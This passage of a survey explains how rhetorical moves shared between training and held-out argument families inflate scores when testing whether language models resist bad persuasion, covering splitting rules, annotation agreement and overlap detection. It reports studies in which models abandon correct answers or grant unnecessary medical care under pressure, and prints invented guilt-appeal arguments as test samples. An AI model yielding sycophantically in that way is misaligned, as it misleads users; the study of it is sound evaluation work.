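# Leakage between training and held-out argument families through shared rhetorical moves

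## What a held-out argument family is meant to show, and how shared moves spoil it

Language models often give up a correct answer when a user argues against it. Developers can train a model to keep its answer when the argument is bad. To test whether the training worked, they need arguments that were not in its training data. One way to get them is to sort arguments into families by a stated rule, such as same topic, same premise or same persuasion technique. Developers then train the model on most of the families and use the remaining one, called the held-out family, only for testing.

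A high score on a held-out family is supposed to show that the model resists kinds of arguments that were absent from its training. That inference fails if the held-out arguments are made of parts that also appear in the training families. A model that has learned to refuse whenever an argument appeals to guilt will refuse a guilt appeal on any topic, whether or not it detects the flaw in the argument.

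No study appears to have measured this effect directly for moral arguments. Most of the evidence comes from argument mining, in which programs find and classify arguments in text, and from persuasion tests on questions with a factual answer.

### The parts of an argument

An argument here is a short text that gives reasons for a conclusion. A premise is a statement the conclusion depends on, and speakers leave many premises unsaid. In *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, Niven and Kao (2019) give the example of arguing that you should take an umbrella because it is raining. The conclusion also depends on the unstated premise that it is bad to get wet.

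Framing is the use of an emotional or social appeal, such as guilt, urgency or flattery, to present a claim. It can shift a model's moral judgement while the facts stay the same. *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (2026) tested models on groups of nearly identical claims, some reasonable and some not. Under an induced negative emotion, models rated the unreasonable claims above the reasonable ones in 4% to 20% of the groups, and smaller models did so more often.

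A rhetorical move is a part of an argument that a speaker can reuse elsewhere, such as a premise, a framing or a stock phrasing. In *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs*, Tan, Chin and colleagues (2025) built a persuasion test from six such techniques found in earlier work, including expert endorsement and negative emotion, which they define as the use of fear, guilt or anger. Each message in the test asserts an answer and then adds an appeal of one of the six types, so the same few moves recur across more than two thousand unrelated questions.

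### How developers train resistance and score it

Developers have a practical motive for this training. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which describes how the company wants Claude to behave, generally favours judgement over strict rules. It makes an exception where the lack of a firm commitment would give people an incentive to manipulate the model.

The simplest method is to train the model to imitate good replies. Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, collected cases in which a model had answered a factual, medical or social-bias question correctly and then yielded to persuasion. They paired each persuasive message with a reply that gives the correct answer, names the tactic in the message, identifies it as rhetoric rather than evidence, and repeats the answer. After training on 400 such examples, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini kept its answer in 98.6% of cases,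 up from 60.1%. Meta's Llama 3.3-70B barely improved, from 13.1% to 13.7%.

Other groups train on pairs of replies. For each persuasive message, the developer supplies a better and a worse reply, and training raises the probability of the better one relative to the worse one. *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, 2024) generated its pairs from debates between two models over trivia questions. At every turn a model produces several alternative replies, so each debate branches. A reply earns one point if its answer is right, plus all the points of the replies that branch from it. When two replies to the same message have different scores, they form a pair, with the higher-scoring one as the better reply.

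To score the result, a tester counts answers that survive. Persuasion resistance is the share of cases in which a model keeps a sound answer after hearing an argument against it, and the flip rate is the share in which it changes its answer. Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026), in *Who Flips?*, ask a multiple-choice question with no argument attached and drop the question if the model gets it wrong. They then present a coherent argument for a wrong option and ask again. On this procedure

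flip rate = answers that became wrong ÷ answers that were right at the start,

and resistance is one minus the flip rate. Seven models tested on questions from 57 subjects had flip rates between 17.5% and 97.3%.

Huang and colleagues print two versions of their robustness formula, one that divides by all questions and one that divides by only the questions the model answered correctly at the start. If a model gets 50 of 100 questions right and then flips on 25 of those, its resistance is 75% by the first version and 50% by the second. The first figure is higher because it includes the 50 questions the model initially got wrong, where it had no correct answer to abandon.

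Moral questions have no answer key, so the tester has to decide in advance which answer is sound. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen (2026) rewrote 2,939 everyday dilemmas from an online forum, changing the wording, the point of view or the persuasive cues but keeping the underlying conflict the same. The models' verdicts were least stable where the dilemma was morally ambiguous. A changed verdict may be reasonable in those cases, so a test of resistance works better with acts that are clearly wrong.

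Resistance is also worth little if the model no longer changes its answer when the argument or evidence is good enough to justify the change. Training can destroy this behavior, called warranted updating. When Tan and colleagues trained the small model Llama-3.1-8B only to resist, its flip rate under misleading arguments on safety questions fell from 94.16% to 0.67%, but its acceptance of valid corrections also fell, from 71.65% to 1.22%. After they added pairs that reward accepting valid corrections, the flip rate was 13.98% and the acceptance rate was 70.33%. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues saw the same overcorrection on trivia questions.

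### Why testers hold out a whole family

The simplest way to split a data set into training and test sets is to set aside arguments at random. Suppose a developer has 100 arguments for lying to a patient and holds out 20 for testing. The other 80 share the same doctor, diagnosis and conclusion with those 20, so a model can do well on the test by learning that this conclusion is always wrong.

This problem appeared early in argument mining. Researchers in the field often use a corpus of more than 25,000 sentences on eight controversial topics, and *TACAM* (2019) describes two ways to split it. The in-topic split divides each topic between training and test. The cross-topic split trains on seven topics and tests on the eighth, which is harder and closer to real use, since nobody can collect training data on every topic in advance. *Cross-topic Argument Mining from Heterogeneous Sources Using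 Attention-based Neural Networks* (2018) gradually added sentences from the target topic to the training data. Once these were available, the models tended to rely more on topic-related information than on features that hold across topics, so a model's score on a random split partly reflects its knowledge of the topic.

Holding out the topic removes that credit but leaves some other kinds. In *Spurious Correlations in Cross-Topic Argument Mining*, Thorn Jakobsen, Barrett and Søgaard examined models trained on some topics and tested on others. The models still relied mostly on spurious correlations, meaning features that happen to occur with the right label, and they generalised only between closely related topics. These models classified sentences and were not being persuaded of anything, but the result bears on any test that relies on a new topic to guarantee new material.

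### An example with 600 arguments

An invented data set of 600 arguments illustrates the difficulty. Each argument is meant to persuade the model to approve a wrong act. The arguments fall into six topic families of 100, and the developer trains the model on five families and holds out the sixth, which is about harming one person to save many. Each argument uses exactly one rhetorical move, although real arguments often combine several.

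| Topic family | Guilt | Loyalty | Emergency | Flattery | "Only outcomes matter" | Expert agreement | Wartime triage analogy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking a promise | 50 | 50 | – | – | – | – | – |
| Lying to a patient | 60 | – | 40 | – | – | – | – |
| Covering up for a colleague | – | 50 | – | 50 | – | – | – |
| Cheating for a good cause | – | – | – | 60 | 40 | – | – |
| Favouring one's own group | – | – | – | – | – | 100 | – |
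| **All training families** | 110 | 100 | 40 | 110 | 40 | 100 | 0 |
| **Harming one to save many (held out)** | 30 | – | 20 | – | 20 | – | 30 |

The split separates the arguments cleanly by topic, since no training argument concerns harming one person to save others, but it does not separate them by move. Guilt, emergency and "only outcomes matter" all occur in training, and they account for 30 + 20 + 20 = 70 of the 100 held-out arguments. These 70 are bridging arguments, meaning arguments whose move also occurs on the other side of the split. The other 30 use a move that does not occur in training, an analogy with wartime triage, where medics leave some of the wounded to die so that they can treat others.

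Here is a guilt argument from the family about lying to a patient:

> Her husband has begged you to tell her the scan was clear. If you insist on the truth and she spends her last weeks in terror, you will have done that to her.

And here is one from the held-out family:

> Five people on this ward need transplants by morning. You could take the organs from one healthy visitor. If you refuse, you will be responsible for their deaths.

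The two texts differ in setting, in the act they recommend and in nearly every content word. But both use the same move, which is to hold the listener responsible for any suffering that follows from a refusal. A model that was rewarded in training for refusing each of 110 versions of this move has had a lot of practice for the second text.

### Three degrees of overlap

Training and test material can overlap as copied text, as paraphrase, or as different texts built on the same move. Copied text is the same argument word for word, apart from formatting, and a computer can find it by comparing strings. A paraphrase makes the same argument about the same case in other words. For example, it may change the husband to a wife and the scan to a biopsy but keep the reasoning. The two guilt arguments above are different texts that share only the move.

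String comparison fails even on paraphrases. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched the training data of an open model, Olmo 3, for duplicates of programming problems. They counted a training item as a semantic duplicate if learning to solve it is enough to solve the test item, however different the wording. No single standard filter removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates they found.

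Their training experiments suggest that not every resemblance is harmful. The model's accuracy on a benchmark of reasoning puzzles was 66.0% before further training. Training it on semantic duplicates of half the puzzles raised its accuracy on the other half to between 86% and 88%. Training it on non-duplicate texts that scored closest to the puzzles on an automatic measure of meaning left accuracy between 65% and 69%. So general similarity did not help, but material that taught a reusable solution helped even on puzzles with no duplicate in training.

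These were reasoning puzzles, and it is unclear how far the result carries over to arguments. If it does, whether learning to refuse one guilt argument is enough to refuse another matters more than how alike the two look.

### When a shared move becomes leakage

Leakage occurs when the training data contains information that helps a model on the test without improving the ability the test is meant to measure. *REFORMS* (2023), a set of reporting standards for research that uses machine learning, similarly describes leakage as a spurious relationship that arises from how researchers collect, sample, process or model their data. One of its examples is a medical data set with different images of the same patient in training and test. The shared patient links the images, much as a shared rhetorical move links two arguments.

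A shared move leaks under two conditions. The move has to occur on both sides of the split, and in training it has to predict the rewarded response. Niven and Kao supply the measures behind both. They studied a task in which a program picks the one of two candidate premises that supports a given claim, and they looked for cues, meaning features that predict the rewarded response without being the reason that the response is right. A cue applies to an item if it occurs in one candidate and not in the other. From this they define

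coverage = items to which the cue applies ÷ all items,

productivity = items on which the cue points to the right answer ÷ items to which it applies.

With two possible answers, a cue is useful if it points to the right one in more than half of the items it applies to. The word "not" applied to 64% of the items and pointed to the right answer in 61% of those, and many weaker cues added to its effect. BERT, a language model, reached 77% on the task at its best. After Niven and Kao balanced the cues across right and wrong answers, its best score was 53%, close to guessing.

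In the 600-argument example, the moves shared with training have a coverage of 70% in the held-out family, which meets the condition on occurrence. Whether they also predict the reward depends on what else the developer trains on. Suppose the training set also includes sound arguments, for which the rewarded reply is to change the answer. If none of them appeals to guilt, an appeal to guilt predicts refusal in 110 cases out of 110. If 110 of them do ("you gave her your word, and she will be stranded"), it predicts refusal in only 110 cases out of 220. That is no better than chance, so the move is useless as a cue even though it still occurs in both the training and held-out arguments. A training set with no sound arguments has a different fault. The model can then get every reward by refusing everything, as the resist-only model of Tan and colleagues nearly did, without relying on any shared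 move.

Some of what a model carries from one argument family to another is worth learning. "Only outcomes matter" is a contestable premise. If a model learns from arguments about cheating why that premise doesn't settle the matter, and applies the lesson to arguments for harming one person to save many, it has learned something its developers would want. But a model that only reacts to the phrase gets the same score. Reacting to a guilt appeal is more clearly a shortcut, because such an appeal can accompany a good argument as easily as a bad one, so it is never the reason that refusal is right.

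How serious the overlap is also depends on what the developer claims. *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (2022) counts dependence between training and test samples as leakage unless the scientific claim is about cases with the same dependence. A developer who claims only that the model withstands familiar appeals on an unfamiliar topic can count all 70 bridging arguments as valid evidence. If the claim is that the model withstands new arguments, only the 30 triage arguments count, and the score on all 100 is inflated by however much it exceeds the score on those 30.

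## Deciding which arguments belong to one family

In the example of 600 arguments, 30 held-out arguments count as new because no training argument uses an analogy with wartime triage. But a developer could reasonably treat the triage analogy and "only outcomes matter" as one move, since both judge an act by its consequences. The training families contain 40 arguments of that kind, so all 100 held-out arguments would be bridging arguments and none would be new. The conclusions a test can support therefore depend on the rule that assigns arguments to families, and a developer has at least seven rules to choose from.

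| Rule for grouping | What it keeps out of training | What can still cross | Claim a good score can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic or conclusion | One subject and the act recommended | Premises, schemes, framings, phrasing | The model resists familiar kinds of argument on a new subject |
| Shared premise | One reason, on every topic | Topics, framings, other reasons for the same conclusion | It resists a new reason |
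| Argument scheme | One pattern of inference | Topics, framings, the content of premises | It resists a new pattern of reasoning |
| Persuasion technique | One way of influencing people | Topics, premises, other techniques in the same text | It resists a new technique |
| Emotional framing | One emotional or social appeal | Topics, premises, schemes | It resists a new appeal |
| Moral foundation or ethical theory | One kind of moral concern | Schemes, framings, phrasing | It resists arguments from a new moral outlook |
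| Author or generating model | One writer's style and habits | Almost everything else | It resists similar arguments from a new writer |

Most of the evidence on these rules comes from researchers who labelled debates, news and online discussions. It shows how often moves recur and how consistently people can label them, but not how a trained model responds to them.

### Topic, premise and moral outlook

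Grouping arguments by topic is the easiest rule to apply, because the label exists before anyone collects the arguments. For *Cross-topic Argument Mining from Heterogeneous Sources Using Attention-based Neural Networks*, Stab, Miller and Gurevych searched the web for the names of their eight topics and took sentences from the top 50 results for each. They define a topic as a controversial matter with two obvious sides. A sentence that only calls for an end to the minimum wage does not count as an argument in their data, because it gives no reason.

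Their cross-topic split has become a convention in argument mining. Models trained on a topic and models trained on the other seven are tested on the same fifth of that topic's sentences, so the difference between their scores measures how much training on the topic helped. A premise that people use in arguments about both abortion and cloning still ends up in both the training and test data.

Topics can also be defined broadly or narrowly. In *Detecting Winning Arguments with Large Language Models and Persuasion Strategies*, Labruna, Modzelewski and colleagues (2026) used software to sort more than 4,000 pairs of online debate messages into four topics, including "Religion and Ethical Debates". If topics were that broad, all six in the 600-argument example would probably be one. Topics with different names can also overlap. According to *Addressing Topic Leakage in Cross-Topic Evaluation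 for Authorship Verification* (2024), such overlap makes scores misleading for programs that judge whether two texts have the same author.

A developer who groups arguments by premise puts every use of the same reason in one family. Competitive debaters keep a stock of such reasons for topics they know little about. *Argument Invention from First Principles* (Bilu, Gera and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of the black-market argument, that a ban drives trade underground, where the product is less safe and criminals take over. This argument works equally well against a ban on pornography and in favour of legal organ sales. Bilu and colleagues compiled 37 recurring themes, each with two opposing claims, and required each theme to fit at least three motions that were not too similar.

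How broad to make a premise is also a choice. The claim that a policy will work fits nearly every policy motion, while a very specific claim fits hardly any. Of the 37 themes, the two broadest each matched about 30% of the 689 motions, and the narrowest matched three. Annotators also checked recorded speeches for the claims that matched the motion and the speaker's side, and found 66% of them present but only 5% stated outright.

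Some of these themes, such as "Greater good" and "Right to privacy", are moral premises. Grouping by moral outlook applies the same rule more broadly. Moral foundations theory, from psychology, sorts moral concerns into types such as care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Philosophers more often sort arguments by whether they appeal to consequences, duties or character. Either scheme can be hard to apply to a short text. The argument about five transplant patients in the example appeals to guilt, but it also assumes that letting people die is as bad as killing someone. Many consequentialists accept that assumption and many of their critics reject it, so an annotator could file the argument under guilt, consequences or both.

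### Scheme, technique, framing and author

An argument scheme is a conventional pattern of reasoning from premises to a conclusion. The philosopher Douglas Walton catalogued many of them. In an appeal to expert opinion, for example, the premise is that an expert asserts a claim, and the conclusion is that the claim is plausibly true. Each scheme comes with critical questions for judging whether a particular use is acceptable. For expert opinion, these include whether the person is an expert in the relevant field and whether other experts agree.

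The critical questions make schemes useful for testing resistance because they separate good and bad uses of the same pattern. A tester who holds out appeals to expert opinion can include some that pass the questions and some that fail. If the model rejects both kinds, it is rejecting the pattern itself, and it fails to update when an argument warrants it.

No list of argument schemes is complete, but a longer list leaves fewer arguments unclassified. *Argumentation Mining in User-Generated Web Discourse* (2016) cites a study in which Walton found that 37.1% of the political arguments he collected fitted none of the study's fourteen schemes. In *Annotating Argument Schemes* (2020), Visser, Lawrence and colleagues applied 60 of Walton's schemes to the first Clinton–Trump debate of 2016, and only 14 of 505 arguments fitted none.

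But they also labelled the debate with a second system, Jean Wagemans' Periodic Table of Arguments, which sorts arguments by their grammatical form and by whether they state facts, values or policies. Argument from example, the most common of Walton's schemes in the debate, is spread across more than ten of Wagemans' types. If a tester held out that scheme, the training and held-out sets would have no Walton scheme in common but would still share many of Wagemans' types.

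Persuasion techniques are ways of influencing someone, whether or not they involve an inference. *How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them* (Zeng, Lin and colleagues, 2024) lists 40 of them, drawn from psychology, communication research, marketing and other fields. They include expert endorsement, complimenting, loyalty appeals, time pressure and logical appeal. The paper groups the techniques into 13 broader strategies by its own count, although its table shows 15.

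Some of these labels are much broader than others. In *Spontaneous Persuasion*, Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026) applied them to 7,657 replies that AI models gave in simulated everyday conversations. Logical appeal occurred in 68.9% of the replies, so a developer who held out that technique would lose most of the data. Zeng and colleagues also use a single label for negative emotional appeals, whereas a developer who groups by framing would separate guilt, fear and anger. If that developer trained a model on guilt and tested it on fear, the test would use a new framing but a technique the model had already seen.

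Technique and framing labels have the advantage of not depending on the topic. *A Cross-Domain Study of the Use of Persuasion Techniques in Online Disinformation* (2024) applies one set of 16 labels, including appeals to fear, authority and values, to texts about COVID-19, climate and other topics. With shared labels, researchers can check whether splitting arguments by topic has left the same technique in both the training and held-out sets.

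Grouping arguments by author separates rhetorical moves much less. In the data of Poungpeth and colleagues, human replies used 27 techniques, and AI models' replies on the same subjects used 26 of them. The techniques differed in frequency, with logical appeal appearing in only 22.6% of the human replies. Individual speakers also differ in how often they use a move. Visser and colleagues counted ten fear appeals among Trump's 292 arguments and one among Clinton's 194. A test on a new author therefore measures whether resistance holds when the style and the frequency of each move change but nearly all the moves are familiar.

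The mix of techniques also varies by topic. Encouragement occurred in 53.1% of the AI replies about mental health, compared with 19.6% overall. A split by topic can therefore change how often a technique appears on each side without removing it from either, and the developer will not notice unless the arguments are labeled by both topic and technique.

### The 600 arguments sorted by move

Sorting the example by rhetorical move produces seven families in place of the six topics:

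| Move family | Arguments | Topics they come from |
|---|---|---|
| Guilt | 140 | Breaking a promise (50), lying to a patient (60), harming one to save many (30) |
| Flattery | 110 | Covering up for a colleague (50), cheating for a good cause (60) |
| Loyalty | 100 | Breaking a promise (50), covering up for a colleague (50) |
| Expert agreement | 100 | Favouring one's own group (100) |
| Emergency | 60 | Lying to a patient (40), harming one to save many (20) |
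| "Only outcomes matter" | 60 | Cheating for a good cause (40), harming one to save many (20) |
| Wartime triage analogy | 30 | Harming one to save many (30) |

Five of the seven families contain more than one topic, so the old topic boundaries split them. Appeals to guilt appear in arguments about promises, lying, and harming one to save many. "Only outcomes matter" appears in arguments about harming one to save many and about cheating, and flattery appears in arguments about cheating and about covering up for a colleague. These shared moves link five of the six topics, so a developer who holds out any one of those five leaves some of its moves in training.

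The exception is favouring one's own group, which shares no move with the rest. Holding it out would produce no bridging arguments. But all 100 of its arguments appeal to expert agreement, so the test would change both the topic and the move. If the model failed, the developer could not tell which change caused it.

Holding out a move has the opposite weakness. If the developer holds out all 140 guilt arguments, the training set still contains 50 arguments for breaking a promise, 40 for lying to a patient and 70 for harming one to save many. A model that has learned to reject those three conclusions can refuse every guilt argument in the test without learning anything about guilt. A good score would support only the claim that the model can resist a new move on familiar topics.

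Arguments in real debates overlap at least as much. In Bilu and colleagues' data, each motion matches 1.95 themes on average, and the typical theme shares motions with about 12 others. If we link every pair of themes that share a motion, 36 of the 37 themes form a single network. The exception is self-determination, which has only three motions. A tester who wanted the training and test sets to share no motions or themes, without discarding any data, could separate only those three motions and the 13% that match no theme from the rest.

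### Labelling the arguments

An argument usually needs several labels. *A Corpus of Persuasion Techniques in Slavic Languages* (2026) contains 7,412 instances of 25 techniques in 222 documents, and some sentences contain more than one technique. An argument that combines guilt with an emergency belongs to both families. If its only label is "emergency", it will stay in training when the developer holds out the guilt family.

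Annotators need a codebook, a document that defines each label, gives examples and settles hard cases. Visser and colleagues added a decision tree of yes-or-no questions to theirs. In a later version, an annotator identifies an appeal to popular opinion by establishing that the argument relies on a source, that it concerns the source's opinion, that the opinion already exists and that the source is a group of people. In an earlier study that they describe, agreement rose from 0.1 among minimally trained annotators to 0.307 after more training and better guidelines, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

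The usual measure of agreement between two annotators is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

Suppose two annotators each mark 20 of 100 arguments as guilt appeals and agree on 90 of the 100. Marking at random at those rates, they would agree on 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 68% of them. Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68), or about 0.69. This correction for chance agreement is large when one label is rare. In one of the subtasks for Wagemans' system, Visser and colleagues' annotators agreed on 98.0% of cases, but kappa was only 0.658 because nearly all the arguments were of one type.

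Krippendorff's alpha is one minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. Researchers often prefer it for labels of techniques because it can compare whole sets of labels and give partial credit when two sets overlap. *LAMUS* (2026), a corpus of legal arguments, reproduces a common scale for kappa on which 0.41 to 0.60 is moderate agreement, 0.61 to 0.80 is substantial and anything higher is almost perfect.

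Published values exist for several of the rules above. Three other corpora provide values for finer components: *LPAttack* (2022) for the logic of attacks on an argument, *A Corpus of Deep Argumentative Structures as an Explanation to Argumentative Relations* (2017) for rhetorical patterns, and *Detecting Propaganda Techniques in Code-Switched Social Media Text* (2023) for propaganda techniques in posts that mix languages.

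| What the annotators labelled | Source | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a sentence argues for or against a topic | *Cross-topic Argument Mining from Heterogeneous Sources Using Attention-based Neural Networks* | κ = 0.721 |
| Recurring themes in debate motions | Bilu and colleagues | κ = 0.60 to 0.63 |
| 60 argument schemes | Visser and colleagues | κ = 0.723 |
| Logic of attacks | *LPAttack* | κ = 0.63 for single parts, 0.49 for a whole debate |
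| Rhetorical patterns | *A Corpus of Deep Argumentative Structures as an Explanation to Argumentative Relations* | κ = 0.45 |
| Persuasion techniques of Zeng and colleagues | Poungpeth and colleagues | κ = 0.597 (macro) or 0.847 (micro) |
| Propaganda techniques | *Detecting Propaganda Techniques in Code-Switched Social Media Text* | α = 0.76 |

Both values for Zeng and colleagues' techniques come from the same 53 replies, after the annotators had discussed their disagreements. The macro average weights every technique equally, while the micro average pools all the decisions, so common techniques dominate it. The gap suggests that agreement was weaker on the rarer techniques, so a tester who holds out a rare technique should check the value for that technique alone. Some published figures also come from an easier comparison. *SemEval-2021 Task 6* (2021) reports an alpha of 0.83 for one annotator,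 but it compares that annotator with the final consolidated labels, not with a second person working independently.

Careful annotators can disagree about which family an argument belongs to. Visser and colleagues describe a passage in which Clinton proposes to raise taxes on the wealthy because it is time they paid their fair share. One annotator classified it as practical reasoning, which recommends an action as a means to a goal, and the other as an argument from values. Both readings are reasonable, and many moral arguments both recommend an action and invoke a value.

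Labelling errors in either direction tend to raise the score on a held-out family. Suppose the developer holds out guilt, and the annotators miss one in ten of the 140 guilt arguments. Those fourteen arguments stay in training under other labels, so the model trains on a move that is supposed to be new to it in the test. If the annotators instead mislabel a flattery argument as guilt, the test includes a move that the model has already seen in training. One precaution is to keep both annotators' original labels and remove from training any argument that either of them marked as guilt.

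Merging labels that annotators confuse makes the families easier to apply, but it also makes each one wider, so a claim about resistance to a new kind of argument becomes harder to interpret. Visser and colleagues mention a study of school science interviews that began with nine schemes and ended with four broader labels, apparently just to improve agreement.

A developer who writes the arguments can record the labels from the start. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (Wang, Yu and Zhang, 2026) tests for sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users at the expense of accuracy. Its test items are built from 1,080 questions and 47 persuasive "skills". A language model combines a question with up to three skills, so every item has a list of its intended moves. The list may still be incomplete, because a model asked for a guilt appeal may well add an appeal to experts. In the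 study by Poungpeth and colleagues, all but three of the 7,657 replies contained at least one persuasion technique, though many of the models were not instructed to persuade. Someone therefore still has to read the finished arguments.

### Whether the model draws the same distinctions

Perfect agreement between annotators would show only that people can tell appeals to guilt from flattery, and the distinction may make no difference to a model. *SycoEval-EM* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that it doesn't, though from medical rather than moral conversations. One model played a patient who wanted unnecessary care, either opioids for back pain, antibiotics for a viral sinus infection or a brain scan for a low-risk headache. Nineteen models available in October 2025 played the doctor, with clinical guidelines in their instructions.

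The patient used one of five tactics: fear, stories about friends and other doctors, persistent challenge, a confident assertion that the treatment was already settled, or references to supposed studies. Over 1,425 conversations, the rate at which the doctors gave in ranged from 35.1% for confident assertion to 39.3% for supposed studies, and no two tactics differed significantly. Peng and colleagues infer that models vulnerable to one form of pressure are generally vulnerable to all of them, and that resistance is a general property of a model's alignment. If they are right, shared moves should matter little, because training against any tactic would protect against the others. A model would then do about as well on new arguments as on bridging arguments.

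The similar averages support this less strongly than they appear to. With 285 conversations per tactic, the study could reliably detect only differences of about 15 percentage points or more, as Peng and colleagues acknowledge. Six of the 19 models gave in either every time or at most once in 75 conversations, so they could show almost no difference between tactics. Under every tactic, the patient also had instructions to reject every refusal, return to the request and escalate over ten exchanges. All five tactics therefore shared persistence, which may explain much of their success. The averages also hide differences between requests. Fear succeeded in 22.1% of the conversations about opioids and 50.5% of those about scans.

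Even a larger study that found identical rates would leave the main question open, because the rates describe models that nobody has yet trained against these tactics. Suppose a model gives in to guilt and to flattery 37% of the time each, and a developer trains it on guilt arguments until it gives in to them only 5% of the time. The rate for flattery might also fall to 5%, or it might stay at 37%. We can't predict which from the rates before training, since equal rates can come from one common weakness or from two separate weaknesses of similar size.

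Research on model internals gives some reason to take seriously the possibility that models have separate weaknesses. In *Gotta Catch them all*, Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026) prompted a Gemma 2 model to agree with users out of warmth, a wish for approval or a wish to avoid conflict. A second model, given only the written replies, identified which of the three was at work 57.8% of the time. A simple classifier using the first model's internal activations was right every time from the 14th layer onward. Its accuracy was still 96.7% when the pressure came only from the situation and no prompt assigned a personality.

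Jain and colleagues argue that these forms of agreement may need different fixes, but they did not train a model to test this. Their results are also compatible with a general weakness, because they found a strong component common to all three forms, and removing the parts specific to each form changed the model's output very little. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) come closer to testing separate fixes. By changing a model's activations directly, they could strengthen or weaken sycophantic agreement without affecting sycophantic praise or genuine agreement. However, these are different behaviours of the model, not responses to different tactics by the user.

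The direct test of whether two tactics belong to one family is to train a model on one and measure the change on the other. Without that result, the fact that models yield equally often to guilt and flattery is not enough reason to merge them. Keeping the finer labels is safer because a developer can merge two labels later with no effort but would have to reread every argument to split one.

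## Finding wording, premises and emotional framings that families share

Annotators mostly find the moves that their codebook lists, so a developer has to search the texts directly for anything else the training and held-out families share. The search can look for the same words, the same premise in different words, or the same emotional framing around different premises. A search for words is easy to run but misses most of what arguments share. Searching for premises or framings requires a language model or human readers, and both make mistakes.

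The evidence on wording comes mainly from tests of coding, mathematics and general knowledge, and the evidence on premises from argument mining and software engineering. Several studies of framing use moral questions, but none trains a model to resist arguments.

### Shared words and phrases

An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words. *MixtureVitae* (2025), which documents an open training data set, describes a typical search for test items in training data. The developers convert the test items to lower case, split them into words, delete very common words, filter out boilerplate such as exam instructions, and list every remaining 13-gram. They then scan the training data for these 13-grams. They also discard any 13-gram that occurs in a benchmark's own training portion. A developer looking for phrases on both sides of a split should leave out that last step, because it deletes those phrases.

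Developers differ on how much overlap counts as a match. *Beyond Rephrasing* (2026) flags a document for a single shared run of 13 words. *Rufus-Air* (2026) checks about 20 eight-word phrases from each test item and drops a training sample that contains at least half of them. *K2-Horizon* (2026) uses runs of eight tokens (words or parts of words) and gives rare runs more weight than common ones. Published overlap figures are therefore often not comparable, as *Excess Separability* (2026) notes about two well-known analyses.

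Finding wording that arguments share requires searching for runs shorter than 13 words. The stock phrase "only outcomes matter" has three words, so a 13-word search will miss it unless the surrounding text matches too. Searching for runs of three to five words would catch it but also return many accidental matches, which makes weighting by rarity more important.

Even a search for long runs can expose a serious mistake. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) found that 175 of the 450 items in its logic test shared a 13-gram with the training data. Both sets came from one pool of problems, which the team hadn't checked because they assumed it was used only for testing. Removing the shared items changed individual scores by 0.7 to 22.2 percentage points. Argument collections run the same risk when they draw on the same debate websites. *An Empirical Analysis of Diversity in Argument Summarization*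 (2024) checked for overlap by calculating what share of the one-, two- and three-word runs in one collection also occurred in another.

Jaccard similarity compares two whole texts:

Jaccard similarity = distinct words in both texts ÷ distinct words in either text.

The two guilt arguments in the 600-argument example end as follows:

> If you insist on the truth and she spends her last weeks in terror, you will have done that to her.

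> If you refuse, you will be responsible for their deaths.

The longer sentence has 19 distinct words and the shorter one has nine. They share "if", "you" and "will", so their similarity is 3 ÷ 25 = 0.12. Now compare the shorter sentence with a piece of flattery:

> If you agree, you will be admired for their rescue.

These two share six of twelve words, which gives 0.50. By this measure, the transplant argument is much closer to flattery than to another appeal to guilt. Deleting common words doesn't help, because both scores then fall to zero.

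A computer can easily compare all 50,000 pairs formed by 500 training arguments and 100 held-out ones. For much larger collections, developers use near-duplicate hashing, usually MinHash. A hash function assigns an arbitrary number to every word or phrase, and the program keeps only the smallest number for each text. The chance that two texts have the same smallest number equals their Jaccard similarity. If the program repeats this with 200 hash functions and two texts have the same smallest number for 160 of them, their estimated similarity is 160 ÷ 200 = 0.80. MinHash saves time, but it misses everything that Jaccard similarity misses.

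An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text, so that texts with similar meanings tend to get similar lists. The usual way to compare two embeddings is cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) ÷ (‖a‖ × ‖b‖).

In this formula, a · b is the sum of the products of the numbers in matching positions, and ‖a‖ is the length of a. Two texts with the embeddings (1, 2) and (2, 1) would have a similarity of (2 + 2) ÷ (√5 × √5) = 0.8. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers. The developer lists each held-out argument's nearest neighbours among the training arguments and reads them.

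Those neighbours may share only a subject. Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, found that embeddings struggled to separate a reworded history question from other questions in the same subject. The transplant argument may likewise be closer to any hospital story than to a guilt appeal about a broken promise. Arguments for and against the same position can also be neighbours, since they often share vocabulary and meaning, according to *Active Learning for Argument Strength Estimation* (2021).

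Families can also share a template. Blanking out the topic words in the transplant sentence leaves "If you ___, you will be responsible for ___", and a program can count the arguments in each family that fit this pattern. Yang and colleagues describe a training problem and a test problem in mathematics that differ in little more than names and numbers, and they leave open whether such a pair counts as contamination. Arguments that share a template should count as contamination in a test of resistance to new arguments, because a model can learn to refuse the pattern whatever fills the blanks.

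If one model writes all the families, it may leave the same traces in each. Yang and colleagues found that CodeAlpaca, a set of 20,000 exercises that an OpenAI model wrote, contained reworded versions of 21 of the 164 problems in HumanEval, a widely used coding test. In arguments, the traces might be a recurring opening or frequent rhetorical questions at the end. They are most harmful when a model writes the bad arguments and people write the sound ones, because style then predicts which arguments to refuse. A developer can look for these traces by having a second model write on the same topics, then listing the phrases that the first model uses far more often.

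### Paraphrases that string matching misses

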